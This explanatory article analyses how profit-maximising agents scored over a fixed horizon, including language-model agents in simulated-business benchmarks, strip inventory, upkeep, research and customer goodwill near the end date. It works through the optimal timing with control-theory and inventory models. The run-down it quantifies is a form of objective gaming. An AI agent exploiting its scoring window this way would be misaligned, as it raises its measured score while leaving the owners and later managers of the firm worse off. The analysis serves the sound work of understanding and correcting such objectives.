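# End-of-episode asset stripping by profit-maximising agents with a fixed horizon

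## What is a fixed-end profit objective, and what counts as asset stripping?

A fixed-end profit objective scores a decision-maker on the money a firm makes up to a set date and ignores whatever the firm earns later. Researchers use such objectives to train and compare artificial agents in simulated businesses. On the last scored day, a firm has not only cash but also unsold goods, machines in some state of repair, know-how, and customers who are likely to come back. An agent that turns these assets into cash before that date raises its score, even if the firm would have earned more by keeping them. This is called end-of-episode asset stripping when the firm continues to operate after the scoring stops.

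In business the term has a narrower sense. The *Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary* defines *asset-stripping* as buying a company in financial difficulties cheaply and selling everything it owns for profit. European law also assumes that someone has acquired the company. Article 30 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/61/EU* (2011) bars the manager of an investment fund from supporting certain dividends, capital reductions and share buy-backs for 24 months after the fund takes control of a company. A fixed-horizon agent can strip assets without a buyer, fraud or intent, because it already runs the firm and only has to pursue its score.

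### Agent, episode and horizon

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns from a numerical reward. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* divides every such problem into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. For example, a program running a small grocery shop receives the state each morning, which consists of the bank balance, the number of goods on the shelves, the condition of the freezer and the date. It then chooses an action, such as setting a price, ordering from the wholesaler or calling the repair engineer. At closing time it receives a reward, always a single number, which for this shop is the day's takings less the day's payments. The agent aims to maximise the expected return, where the return in the simplest case is the sum of rewards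 up to a final step T.

An episode is one complete run of the shop, from its starting state to the date on which scoring stops. The simulator then resets the shop, so the state in which one episode ends, such as with bare shelves, does not affect the next. The horizon, T, is the number of periods for which the agent's reward counts, and the end date is the last of those periods, whether or not the shop would open again the next day.

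Some authors use "episodic" more loosely, for runs that may end at any time. *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes these from runs with a fixed horizon: a shop that shuts whenever its money runs out has episodes of random length, while a shop scored over exactly 365 days has a fixed horizon. With a fixed horizon, the best policy generally depends on the time. The shop should restock a half-empty shelf in March, but perhaps not in the last week of December. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) therefore argues that the state should include the time remaining whenever the task is to do well over a fixed period. Without it, the agent cannot tell March from December when the shelf looks the same.

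The usual alternative to a horizon is discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ below one for each step of delay. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that discounting also suits a process that may stop at each step with probability 1 − γ. A shop that could close on any day has no known last week to prepare for. A finite horizon makes the discount unnecessary because the sum of rewards is finite anyway, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) considers it an advantage that the undiscounted form does not favour early rewards over late ones. If the horizon T is 365 days, a dollar earned on day 364 counts as much as one earned on day 1, but a dollar earned on day 366 counts for nothing.

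### Cash flows plus a terminal value

Written out, the objective has two parts:

J = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T + S(x_T)

Here c_t is the cash received in period t minus the cash paid out, x_T is the list of everything the firm holds at the end date, and S is the terminal value, the amount the objective credits for those holdings. The same form appears in *On Exact Dual and Mixed-Integer Reformulations for Finite Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which adds a terminal revenue that depends on the final state and notes that an earlier model set this term to zero. The term also affects earlier decisions, because a planner solves such a problem by backward induction, starting from the terminal values and working out the best action for each period in turn, back to the first. For example, the credit for stock left on the last day affects whether an order was worth placing the week before.

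The cash flows from period 1 to T add up to the change in the bank balance, so their sum already includes the cash. An objective that "counts only cash" therefore sets S to zero for everything else. Scoring the final bank balance is equivalent, because it differs from that sum only by the opening balance, which no action can change. For example, Epoch AI describes the headline score of Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending business, as the money balance at the end of the year. Under this rule, a shop with $10,000 and bare shelves scores higher than a shop with $9,900, full shelves and a working freezer.

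Many simulators give some credit for leftover goods. Salvage value is the price that leftover stock or equipment fetches, or that the scoring rule assigns, at the end date. In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), for example, eight firms compete in a simulated market for 500 days. A firm's score is its final cash, plus its inventory (including paid goods still in transit) at a fixed liquidation price, minus the value of its starting cash and stock on the same basis. The three products cost $26, $48 and $85 a unit to buy, and the score credits $8, $15 and $26. Each firm opens with goods that would cost $51,800 to replace and that enter the accounts at $16,000. Production capacity, knowledge, goodwill and unfinished projects add nothing to the score. Yan and colleagues call the score a "finite-horizon liquidation-value gain", distinguish it from accounting income, and note that the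 horizon gives firms an incentive to avoid late investments.

A firm's worth to whoever runs it next is its continuation value, which is what it would earn after the end date under competent management, given the state it is left in. Neither cash nor salvage measures this. For a task with no natural end, an identity in Pardo and colleagues equates the value of a state with the expected reward up to the time limit plus the discounted value of the agent's state when the limit is reached. A fixed-end objective replaces the second term with S(x_T). Where S is less than the continuation value, running the firm down can increase the objective.

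### The stocks a firm holds

An asset stock is anything a firm builds up that earns money later. Five kinds recur in simulated firms, and the equations in *CEO Arena* assign numbers to most of them. Those numbers are design choices and were not estimated from real companies.

Cash increases with sales and decreases with spending on purchases, wages and repairs. It loses value only through inflation, and it contributes to earnings only indirectly, by paying for the other stocks and keeping the firm solvent. In *CEO Arena*, a firm whose cash is below zero at the daily settlement permanently leaves the market.

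Inventory builds up through orders, which the firm pays for at once and receives after a delay of five to ten days in that market. It falls as customers buy and, in a real grocery, as food spoils. Holding it costs two to six cents per unit per day in *CEO Arena*, or between 23% and 28% of purchase cost over a year. Inventory makes money by being available when a customer wants to buy. When a firm in the simulation cannot fill a new order, customers switch to another offer or buy nothing for an average of 76% of the missing units, and wait in a queue for the rest.

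Equipment stays in good condition when a firm buys good machines and services them, though its condition declines with use and age. Good condition earns money by keeping the business open and reducing breakdowns. Servicing a freezer earns nothing visible that day, but it saves a cabinet of food from spoiling in July. *CEO Arena* does not model equipment condition. Its firms buy capacity in steps, from 60 units a day up to 200, and set a daily budget for reliability, but the chance of a failure depends on that day's spending and workload, not on past neglect. Cutting the reliability budget makes failures more likely that day. Each failure that reaches a customer costs the firm $12 to put right, and failures also increase support requests and lower customer satisfaction, but they do not damage the machines.

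In *CEO Arena*, research and development builds knowledge slowly and partly by chance. Daily development spending takes a week to mature, and the larger research projects have median durations of 45, 90 and 150 days. Knowledge then earns money by raising product quality, but with diminishing returns, because quality rises with the logarithm of accumulated knowledge. The stock loses only 0.045% a day, so about 80% of it is left after 500 days, and it would take more than four years to lose half.

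Goodwill, in the sense that matters for later sales, is customers' accumulated awareness, satisfaction and loyalty. (Accountants use the word for an item that appears on the books after an acquisition, which is a different thing.) Yan and colleagues model the three parts separately and reserve the name goodwill for the advertising part:

G_t = (1 − 0.025) G_{t−1} + 0.08 A_t

A_t is the firm's share of customers' attention on day t, which depends on its own advertising and on its rivals'. Awareness rises with G but levels off. If the advertising stops, G halves in about 27 days. Satisfaction is a running average of recent experience with a half-life of 17 days, in which a bad experience counts 1.8 times as much as a good one. Loyalty follows satisfaction with a further lag. Awareness, satisfaction and loyalty all bring in revenue by making a customer more likely to choose the firm over a rival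 at a given price.

### Why simulators stop on a fixed date

Real firms seldom have a last day, so a simulation's end date usually reflects the researcher's needs. One reason to set an end date is to train an agent over many runs. Pardo and colleagues observe that short stretches of interaction with frequent resets are often more efficient than one endless run, because they expose the agent to more varied situations. Another reason is to compare results, since final balances mean little unless the firms started alike and traded for equally long. This is why every firm in *CEO Arena* begins with the same $516,000 of cash and salvage and stops on day 500, and why Vending-Bench 2 averages five one-year runs.

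A longer market would also take more computation. The 53 runs of *CEO Arena* used at least 8.25 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and a market twice as long would need roughly twice as many. *CEO Arena* uses a horizon of 500 days, more than three times the longest median research project, so that a slow investment made early, such as on day 50, could still mature and the agent could still revise its plans. The long horizon does not help an investment made near the end, such as on day 450.

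*Gymnasium* (2024), a paper on a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments, separates termination, where the task is over and no further reward exists, from truncation, where a time limit stops a run that could have continued. The two call for different behaviour, and Pardo and colleagues say that treating a time limit as the end of the task is a common mistake. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise notes that an artificial cutoff biases the estimated values, because the rest of the return is left out.

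### Wind-down, stripping and the size of the loss

Suppose the grocery's lease expires on 31 December and the owner is retiring. In the last weeks, a good manager stops reordering, sells off the tins at a discount, cancels the freezer service and cuts the hours at the counter. These steps are a correct wind-down, because nobody will use the stock, the freezer or the customers' good opinion in January. Now suppose the shop reopens on 2 January under the same name, and the agent took the same steps. The December accounts are identical, but the new manager has a failing freezer, a week's wait for deliveries, and regulars who have found another grocer.

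No list of actions can therefore settle whether an agent stripped a firm. The answer turns on a fact outside the score, namely whether the firm carries on, and on how much the actions cost it if it does. The loss is the fall in continuation value minus the extra cash taken:

Loss = [V(x_ref) − V(x_T)] − [C_T − C_ref]

V is the continuation value of the stocks other than cash, and C is cash at the end date. The subscript "ref" marks a reference run, in which a competent manager planned past that date. A run counts as stripping when the loss is positive and the extra cash raised the score. The formula excludes any salvage credit for unsold goods, because no money has changed hands and V already includes the goods.

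Some invented figures for the grocery show how the terms combine:

| Step in December | Extra cash by the end date | Fall in continuation value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the freezer service | $300 | $700 | $400 |
| Stop reordering | $900 | $1,150 | $250 |
| Cut hours at the counter | $200 | $650 | $450 |
| Total | $1,400 | $2,500 | $1,100 |

In the middle row, the shop starts January short of $900 worth of goods, but it has the $900 in cash, so its only loss is the $250 of profit it misses while it waits for the wholesaler. If the shop really closes, every entry in the continuation value column becomes zero (ignoring what a dealer might pay for the freezer), and the same actions in December produce a net gain of $1,400.

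The loss can also be negative in a shop that stays open. If the agent drops a $150 newspaper advertisement that would have brought in only $100 of profit, all of it after New Year, the loss is minus $50, and the cut was sound management whatever the date. These figures depend heavily on the reference run. Measured against a manager who overspends on advertising and repairs, ordinary thrift yields extra cash with little fall in V. If the reference manager also neglects the freezer, the comparison won't show the damage.

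## Why does an optimiser gain by running a business down before the end date?

In the grocery example, the agent gave up $2,500 of the shop's future value for $1,400 in cash, because its score counted only the cash. The same trade arises in almost any firm with a fixed end date. An asset adds to the score only through what it can earn before that date, and the time left shrinks every day. Eventually the asset can no longer earn enough in the remaining days to repay the cost of maintaining it. Economists and control theorists worked out this result decades ago, and the simplest derivation starts on the last day.

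### Working back from the last day

Suppose the agent can pay for better service, such as a second person at the counter, so that more customers come back. The agent pays at closing time, and the spending first affects sales the next morning. On the last scored evening, spending on service reduces the scored profit, and any extra sales come too late to be scored. The best amount to spend is therefore zero, whatever condition the shop is in.

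On the second-to-last evening, the agent already knows what it will do on the last one, so it only has to compare the dollar with one day's extra takings. The evening before that, it compares the dollar with two days' worth, and so on back to the start. This backward induction splits a year-long plan into 365 small problems, because at each step the agent has already solved all the later ones.

The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, writes the same procedure in one line:

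W_t(x) = max over a of [ c_t(x, a) + W_{t+1}(x′) ], with W_{T+1}(x) = S(x)

W_t(x) is the best score the agent can earn from day t onwards if the firm holds assets x. The action is a, the day's cash flow is c_t, and x′ is what the firm holds the next morning. If sales are uncertain, the agent maximises the expected value of the bracket. In *The Maximum Principle*, a chapter of *Optimal Control Theory*, Sethi (2019) derives the continuous-time version from Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the firm's remaining decisions must be the best ones for its current state, whatever it did before.

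S is the only term in the equation that refers to anything after the end date. If S is zero for the freezer and the regular customers, their usefulness in January doesn't affect any decision in the plan.

### The shadow price and the transversality condition

The shadow price of an asset, written λ, is the extra future scored reward from holding one more unit of it now. It is the derivative of W_t with respect to that asset. Sethi describes it as the highest price that a rational decision maker would pay for a very small addition to the stock.

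A result called the transversality condition fixes the shadow price at the end date. Woodward (2024), in *End points and transversality conditions*, a set of lecture notes from Texas A&M University, explains it with a manager who looks after an asset for a fixed time and may leave it in any condition. The manager in effect chooses the final stock. At the best choice, a slightly larger or smaller final stock can't improve the total, so its shadow price must be zero. If the objective does pay for leftovers, the shadow price equals the payment for the last unit:

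λ_T = ∂S/∂x at x = x_T, and so λ_T = 0 if S gives the asset no value

In *CEO Arena*, by Yan and colleagues, the scoring rule credits $8 of salvage value for each unit of the cheapest product left at the end of day 500, so that is the unit's shadow price. An extra unit of customer goodwill has a shadow price of zero at that point because it adds nothing to the score.

Woodward points out that when an asset's shadow price is zero, an extra unit may still add to the benefits at the final moment. The grocery's regulars buy as much on 31 December as they did on the 30th, but a newly won regular would have no scored day left on which to buy anything. The condition also depends on the manager being free to choose the final state. Woodward's counterexample is a car hired for three days under a contract that requires it to come back with five gallons in the tank, so the driver can't choose how much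 fuel remains.

Before the end date, the shadow price is the terminal price plus what one more unit would earn in the meantime. *The intuition behind optimal control as explained by Dorfman (1969)* (2024), from the same course, illustrates this with an asset that neither grows nor wears out and earns u per unit of time. At time s its shadow price is (T − s)u, which falls linearly to zero at T. The economist Robert Dorfman described the fall as the rate at which an asset's "potential contribution to profits becomes its past contribution". If the asset also grows by itself, the price falls faster, because a unit added later misses some of both the growth and the earnings.

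Sethi combines the two effects of an action in an expression called the Hamiltonian:

H = current profit + λ × change in the stock

An agent that knows the right λ can maximise H separately each day, because λ already accounts for the future's value to the score. With no terminal value, the second term of H vanishes at the end date, and the best action is the one that makes the most money immediately. The agent's objective and foresight are the same as in January, but on that day its best action is the same as that of a manager who never looks ahead.

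### One dollar of service, worked in full

Let one dollar of service, spent this evening, bring in m dollars of profit tomorrow. The effect fades by a fraction d each day as customers forget, so the dollar brings in m(1 − d) the day after, then m(1 − d)², and so on. With n scored days left, the total is a geometric series:

m + m(1 − d) + … + m(1 − d)^(n−1) = m(1 − (1 − d)^n)/d

If the scoring never stopped, the total would approach R = m/d, the lifetime return. The scored return is therefore R(1 − (1 − d)^n), and the dollar pays for itself when this reaches one. Solving for n gives the payback time:

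n* = ln(1 − 1/R) / ln(1 − d)

Advertising goodwill in *CEO Arena* fades at a rate of d = 0.025 a day. At that rate, a dollar invested with a lifetime return of $2 (m = 5 cents a day) takes 27.4 days to earn back, and one with a lifetime return of $1.25 (m = 3.125 cents a day) takes 63.6 days. The first investment is therefore profitable only if at least 28 days remain, and the second only if at least 64 remain. The returns are invented for illustration.

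| Scored days left | R = $2: return before the end date | R = $2: value after it | R = $1.25: return before the end date | R = $1.25: value after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $1.99 | $0.01 | $1.24 | $0.01 |
| 100 | $1.84 | $0.16 | $1.15 | $0.10 |
| 64 | $1.60 | $0.40 | $1.00 | $0.25 |
| 28 | $1.02 | $0.98 | $0.63 | $0.62 |
| 7 | $0.32 | $1.68 | $0.20 | $1.05 |
| 0 | $0.00 | $2.00 | $0.00 | $1.25 |

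The optimiser cuts the least profitable investments first. A dollar that would eventually return $5 is repaid in nine days, so the optimiser keeps investing it until the last week or so. It stops investing a dollar that would eventually return $1.10 when more than three months remain. This difference is larger because returns fade over time. Without fading, an investment whose return starts at 5 cents a day would repay a dollar in 20 days, and one that starts at 3.125 cents would take 32. With fading, the first payback time grows by less than half and the second doubles, because the weaker investment depends more on its later, smaller returns.

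The same calculation shows how much the agent gains. Suppose the shop normally spends $100 an evening on service with R = $2. If the agent stops spending for the last 28 evenings, it saves $2,800 and loses about $1,540 of scored sales, so its score rises by about $1,260. If R is $1.25, the agent stops for the last 64 evenings and gains about $2,410. Cutting the weaker investment therefore raises the score more, although that investment is worth less to the firm.

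Buratto, Grosset and Viscolani (2005), in *Linear models and advertising*, reach the same formula in continuous time. They start from Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model, in which advertising builds up a stock of goodwill that decays at a constant rate δ. For a product sold during a single season, the shadow price of goodwill is the profit on one more sale, divided by δ and multiplied by 1 − e^(−δ(T − t)). This falls to zero at the end of the season, as the value of the service dollar does. Their firm has no sales after the season, so in this report's terms it is winding down correctly. The formula would be the same for a firm that still had customers to serve the next day, if its objective counted only profit made before the end date.

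### What changes when the score pays for what is left

After n days, a fraction (1 − d)^n of the dollar's effect remains. In a shop that stays open, that remainder will go on to earn R(1 − d)^n. If the objective credits this amount at the end date, the dollar is worth

R(1 − (1 − d)^n) + R(1 − d)^n = R

Because n has dropped out, a dollar with R = $2 is worth $2 both with 200 days left and on the last evening, so there is no date at which the agent should stop. The table shows this too, since each pair of columns adds up to the lifetime return in every row.

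In this simple case, crediting only part of the remaining value can be enough. If the objective credits a fraction f of that value, a dollar spent on the last evening on a service that returns R dollars earns fR, which covers its cost when f is at least 1/R. A 50% credit would protect the service that returns $2, but the service that returns $1.25 needs 80%. Estimating such values for a real set of assets is a separate, harder problem.

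The same algebra gives the loss defined earlier, which is the fall in continuation value minus the extra cash. For a dollar withheld with n days left, the extra cash is 1 − R(1 − (1 − d)^n) and the fall in continuation value is R(1 − d)^n. The difference is R − 1 on any date, so the date affects only whether the agent has an incentive to cause the loss. When the agent cancels $100 of service with R = $2 each evening for 28 evenings, the continuing firm gains $1,260 of extra cash but loses about $4,060 of later profit, a net loss of $2,800. For the service with R = $1.25, the net loss over 64 evenings is $1,600.

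### Sudden stops and gradual declines

In the worked example, every dollar spent on service on a given evening returns the same amount. That amount is more than a dollar with 28 days left but not with 27, so the agent spends its whole service budget one evening and nothing the next. Control theorists call such a policy bang-bang. It arises when the Hamiltonian is linear in the action. The best action then lies at one of its limits and jumps to the other if the balance between cost and shadow price changes sign. Buratto and colleagues report bang-bang policies in several studies of seasonal products with linear advertising costs.

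Real spending usually has diminishing returns. The first dollar spent each evening keeps the counter open and may return $5 over its lifetime, while the hundredth pays for minor refinements and may return $1.25. The agent stops spending each dollar when too little time remains to earn it back, so it drops the hundredth about two months before the end and the first only in the last nine days. The budget therefore shrinks gradually, even though spending of each individual dollar stops abruptly.

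One of Sethi's examples follows this pattern. Each unit of a stock earns 2 per unit of time, and the stock also grows by itself. The manager can add to it with an effort u between 0 and 2, at a cost of 3u + u², over a horizon of 2. The shadow price, which is the value of an extra unit of stock at time t, is 2(e^(2−t) − 1). The best effort stays at its maximum until about t = 0.50, then declines to zero at about t = 1.08. The manager adds nothing for the remaining 46% of the horizon, because even the smallest effort costs 3 per unit and an extra unit of stock is then worth less than that.

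In the seasonal advertising model of Buratto and colleagues, cost is proportional to u², so the first small amount of advertising costs almost nothing. The firm reduces its advertising throughout the season but reaches zero only at the final moment. Whether upkeep stops early or gradually declines to zero therefore depends on what the first unit costs. Repairs by an engineer who charges a call-out fee resemble Sethi's case, in which upkeep stops early. Shop staffing is closer to the Buratto model if an assistant can stay just ten minutes longer.

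### A fixed end and a high discount rate

Impatience, the more familiar explanation for short-sighted management, also reduces investment, but its effect is constant over time. If the agent discounts at a rate r per day and has no end date, a dollar spent on service is worth m/(r + d) whenever the agent spends it. At 1% a day, which is extreme, that dollar is worth $1.43 if R = $2 and $0.89 if R = $1.25. The agent therefore buys the first kind of service every evening and never buys the second.

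An undiscounted agent scored over 365 days buys both kinds until day 301, only the better kind until day 337, and neither after that. In spring, the impatient agent's shop has worse service than the undiscounted agent's, but by New Year's Eve it has better service.

General results about sequential decisions support this contrast. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) calls a policy static if it assigns one action to each state whatever the date, so that a half-empty shelf gets the same response in December as in March, and dynamic if the action may change with time. Scherrer and Lesner (2012) note in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* that at least one optimal policy is static when the horizon is infinite, the discount rate is constant and the environment follows the same rules every day.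 *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that one can take the rule an optimal policy uses on any single date, apply it on all dates, and still have an optimal policy.

With a finite horizon, the optimal policy no longer stays the same over time. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026), a physics paper, splits the optimal finite-horizon policy into a stationary phase and a non-stationary phase near the end, when little future reward remains. The rules of the environment are the same in both phases, so the policy changes only because the end is approaching.

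Buratto and colleagues find that the infinite-horizon version of the advertising model also has a steady state, in which the firm advertises just enough to replace the goodwill that decays. Their steady-state equation implies that a higher discount rate lowers the stock of goodwill the firm maintains, but the firm then holds that lower level indefinitely.

A falling shadow price can hide this difference, because economists often express λ in the money of the starting date. The lecture notes on Dorfman give the example of a resource with a marginal value of $1,000 in year 30, which is worth only $231 in year 0 at a discount rate of 5% a year. A λ that shrinks over time may therefore reflect only this conversion. In the money of the day, the shadow price stays constant in a discounted steady state, but still falls to zero when there is a fixed end and no terminal value.

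Realistic discount rates also matter much less for assets that fade quickly than for those that fade slowly. At 10% a year, the dollar with R = $1.25 is still worth $1.24, but the knowledge stock in *CEO Arena*, which fades by 0.045% a day, would lose more than a third of its lifetime value.

### Wouldn't a competent agent keep the firm healthy?

For most of the episode, a profit-maximising agent has reason to look after the business, because a healthy firm earns more than a neglected one. With 364 days left, the dollar of service with R = $2 earns almost the full $2 within the scored period. The fixed-horizon agent and a permanent owner would both pay for it, so their behaviour well before the end date would look the same.

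Upkeep stops being profitable once the remaining time is shorter than its payback time. The shop earns more on 20 December if its customers are loyal, but that loyalty comes mostly from service in the autumn, which the agent has already paid for, and it doesn't disappear at once if the agent stops upkeep in December. The agent collects the returns on past upkeep and saves the cost of new upkeep, whose returns would arrive after the end date.

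An optimiser still has reason to prevent damage that would appear before the end date. If skipping the freezer service on 1 December would probably spoil a cabinet of food by the 15th, the loss counts towards the score, so a good planner pays the engineer. The optimiser has an incentive to neglect only those things whose expected consequences fall mostly after the end date.

The derivation doesn't assume malice or a hidden goal. Solving the Bellman equation in a spreadsheet would produce the same cuts. The agent doesn't need to know who will run the shop in January, because that person's profits aren't part of the calculation.

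Skill makes the problem worse, because the gain depends on when the agent stops the service. In the example with $100 of service an evening and R = $2, stopping it for the last seven evenings adds about $600 to the score, and stopping for the last 28 adds about $1,260. Stopping for the last 60 adds only about $250, and an agent that stops for 65 or more scores lower than if it had never stopped. A crude cost-cutter can therefore miss the gain. An agent that knows the end date and can estimate m and d will find the best time to stop, and in this example no agent that keeps up the service to the end can score higher.

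This applies to exact maximisers, and trained agents or language models may fall well short of exact maximisation. In the main evaluation of *CEO Arena*, 145 of the 216 company results were negative and 16 were bankruptcies, and the weakest language model lost about $435,000 on average. Agents at that level would probably raise their scores far more by improving pricing and purchasing than by timing a run-down well.

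## How are inventory, maintenance, research and customer goodwill each run down?

The four main assets run down in different ways. An agent can sell inventory for cash within days. With machines and research, it can usually only stop spending and rely on earlier work. It can run down customer goodwill both by no longer spending on it and by charging loyal customers more. The classic models of these decisions mostly describe owners who plan sensibly around a real sale or closing date, but the same calculations apply when the firm continues past the agent's horizon.

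### Inventory: the last order and the clearance sale

The standard model of a last order is the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor buys papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one, and by evening the unsold papers are nearly worthless. Let p be the selling price, c the purchase cost and v the salvage value of a leftover unit. One more unit earns p − c if it sells and loses c − v if it doesn't. The vendor should therefore keep adding units until the probability that demand is no greater than the stock reaches the critical ratio:

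(p − c)/(p − v)

The cheapest product in *CEO Arena* has an opening price of $40, a unit cost of $26 and a salvage value of $8. An extra unit gains $14 if it sells and loses $18 if it doesn't, so the ratio of the gain to the sum of the two is 14/32, or 0.4375. The agent's last order should therefore cover demand up to about the 44th percentile, which leaves a 56% chance of running out. The two more expensive products have ratios of 0.45 and 0.46 at their opening prices.

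In the middle of the run, a leftover unit costs the agent only $0.02 for a day's storage, rather than $18, because the shop can sell it the next day and order one fewer. The ratio becomes 14/14.02, or about 0.999, so the agent should almost never run out. The ratio stays above 0.998 even if about a quarter of disappointed customers are willing to wait, as they are in that market.

In an invented example, an order has to cover ten days, and total demand over those days is normally distributed with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. The mid-run ratio gives a target of about 160 units, and the final ratio gives 97. The agent spends $1,638 less by buying 63 fewer units. It misses about ten sales and has less stock left to earn salvage credit, but its expected score still rises by about $830.

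The next manager then finds about seven units on the shelf and, if the agent has stopped ordering, none on the way. A delivery takes a week, and customers want 70 units in that time. If the shop loses 76% of the sales it can't fill, as firms in *CEO Arena* do on average, it loses about 48 sales and $670 of profit. Most of the damage comes from the wait, because the shop can replace the missing goods with the cash it didn't spend.

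Delivery times also make the last worthwhile order earlier. In *CEO Arena* goods take five to ten days to arrive, and goods paid for but still in transit count towards the score at the same $8. A unit is worth ordering only if the chance that it arrives in time and sells exceeds 56%. If every delay from five to ten days is equally likely, an order with seven days left has a 50% chance of arriving by the end date, so the agent shouldn't place it even if customers are certain to want the goods. With eight days left the chance is two-thirds, and the agent should order only enough to cover demand up to about its 16th percentile. These figures slightly overstate the case for ordering, because a late delivery also leaves fewer days to sell.

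Real purchasing also involves delivery delays and lost sales. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) trained purchasing agents for Amazon in a setting with random delivery times, where a later order may arrive before an earlier one. They cite surveys in which only 15% to 23% of customers would delay a purchase when an item is out of stock. They also note that ordering up to a fixed target, as in the example above, is not exactly optimal when deliveries take time and unfilled sales are lost.

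The reward in Madeka and colleagues is sales revenue minus purchase cost, with no credit for unsold stock. This does no harm in their problem because the sum of rewards has no end date, so the stock counts when it eventually sells. If the sum stopped at a date T, v would be zero and the critical ratio for the $40 product would fall to 14/40, or 35%. Their formula also lets the buyer return goods to the supplier at the current purchase cost. With a fixed end date, an agent could therefore keep full shelves until the last day and then return everything for cash.

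An agent that finds itself with too much stock near the end can still cut prices. Sethi gives the usual pricing formula for a firm with no close rivals:

best price = cost of one more sale × η/(η − 1)

η is the elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in sales for each 1% rise in price. If η is about 2.86, the profit-maximising price for a unit that costs $26 is $40. In the middle of the run, the relevant cost is $26 because the shop has to replace what it sells. On the last day the agent has no reason to replace anything, so the relevant cost is the $8 salvage value it gives up by selling a unit. With η unchanged, the formula then gives $12.31, the lowest price the agent would choose however large the surplus.

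Most surpluses can be cleared with a smaller price cut. Suppose the agent holds 200 units and would sell 100 of them at $40 before the end date. That would score $4,800, of which $4,000 is sales and $800 is salvage credit for the unsold units. At $31.38 it sells all 200 for $6,276, which raises the score by $1,476. But the extra 100 units add $2,276 in cash, because customers who would have paid $40 also get the discount. A shop that stays open must spend $2,600 to replace those units, so the sale leaves it $324 worse off. It loses more if customers have stocked up and buy less in January.

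### Maintenance: upkeep before a sale date

Thompson (1968), in *Optimal Maintenance Policy and Sale Date of a Machine*, treated upkeep and the sale date as one decision. In the version that Sethi presents, a machine has a resale value x, and its output is proportional to that value. The owner chooses upkeep u and the sale date T to maximise

discounted sum of (πx − u) up to T + discounted x(T)

where x falls by an amount d each month and rises by g for each dollar of upkeep. The last term is the price the buyer pays. Thompson found that the best upkeep is bang-bang, so the owner spends the maximum until some date and nothing afterwards.

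In Sethi's numerical example, a machine starts with a resale value of 100, loses 2 a month without upkeep and produces 10% of its value each month. Upkeep becomes less effective as the machine ages, and the owner discounts at 5% a month. The best plan is full upkeep for the first 10.6 months, then none for the remaining 70% or so of the time until the machine is sold for 40 at 34.8 months. On the day of the sale, a dollar of upkeep would raise the price by only 33 cents.

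If the owner still had to give up the machine at 34.8 months but received nothing for it, under the same equations the owner would stop upkeep at month 7.8. The resale price extends upkeep by almost three months because a better machine sells for more. The difference can be much larger when upkeep remains effective. Suppose, with no discounting, that a dollar of upkeep always adds 80 cents of resale value and therefore 8 cents of output a month. An owner who will sell the machine continues upkeep until 2.5 months before the end, while an agent that gets no credit for the machine's condition stops 12.5 months before the end.

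Upkeep costs $100 a month, so the agent saves $1,000 by stopping it ten months earlier. It loses $600 of output before the end date, so its score rises by $400, but the machine is worth $800 less at the end. A firm that keeps the machine is $400 worse off overall. If each dollar of upkeep added a full dollar of resale value, the owner who expects to sell would never stop paying for it.

If upkeep has diminishing returns, spending on it declines gradually, as in an extension that Sethi describes. The next figures, also invented, assume no discounting, monthly output of 10% of resale value, and an effect of upkeep that grows with the square root of spending.

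| Months before the end | Monthly upkeep if the resale price reflects condition | Monthly upkeep if the score ignores condition |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $90.00 | $40.00 |
| 10 | $40.00 | $10.00 |
| 5 | $22.50 | $2.50 |
| 0 | $10.00 | $0.00 |

Upkeep falls in both columns because the machine's condition is worth more in use than on the market. In Sethi's example, a dollar of resale value would produce $2 of discounted output if the machine ran forever, but it brings in only $1 when the machine is sold. A resale price that reflects condition therefore slows the decline without stopping it. It also makes the owner bear part of the loss, since a buyer pays less for a worn machine. An agent whose score ignores the machine's condition bears none of the loss that comes after the end date.

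In *Optimal Maintenance and Sale Age for a Machine Subject to Failure* (1971), Morton Kamien and Nancy Schwartz modelled a machine that produces the same output at any age until it fails. Its natural chance of failure rises with age, and maintenance removes a fraction of that chance. The owner can sell a working machine, but a failed one is worth only its junk value. On the last day, the owner should buy maintenance until the cost of removing one more unit of failure risk equals the resale price minus the junk value.

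For example, if a working freezer sells for $800 and a broken one for $100, preventing a certain breakdown on the last day is worth $700, so the owner should pay up to $7 to cut the risk by one percentage point. Ten days earlier, if the freezer earns $30 a day, the limit is about $10 because a breakdown would also lose about $300 in earnings. An agent that gets no credit for the freezer's final value would pay only about $3 ten days before the end and nothing on the last day. An agent credited with the same amount whether or not the freezer works would do the same, because a breakdown wouldn't reduce its credit.

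*Optimal Maintenance and Sale Age for a Machine Subject to Failure* also shows that the rate of upkeep never rises as the machine ages, although spending on it need not fall. In Sethi's presentation, removing a given fraction of the failure risk costs more as the natural risk grows. Spending can therefore stay steady while protection declines, and an owner who looks only at the accounts may not notice. Alain Bensoussan and Sethi later treated failures explicitly as random in *The Machine Maintenance and Sale Age Model of Kamien and Schwartz* and obtained the same maintenance and sale decisions.

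Upkeep doesn't always fall throughout a machine's life. *Maintaining Capital in the Presence of Obsolescence* (Wakutsu, 2011) extends Thompson's model to include diminishing returns to upkeep and new technology that makes the asset obsolete. If the asset wears out faster than the owner discounts the future, the optimal spending on upkeep falls steadily. If it wears out more slowly, spending may first rise and then fall, or move in one direction throughout, but it never falls and then recovers. An agent that doesn't discount is in the first case if the asset wears out at all, so its spending should fall steadily, provided that it spends something at the start and the asset is below its original condition.

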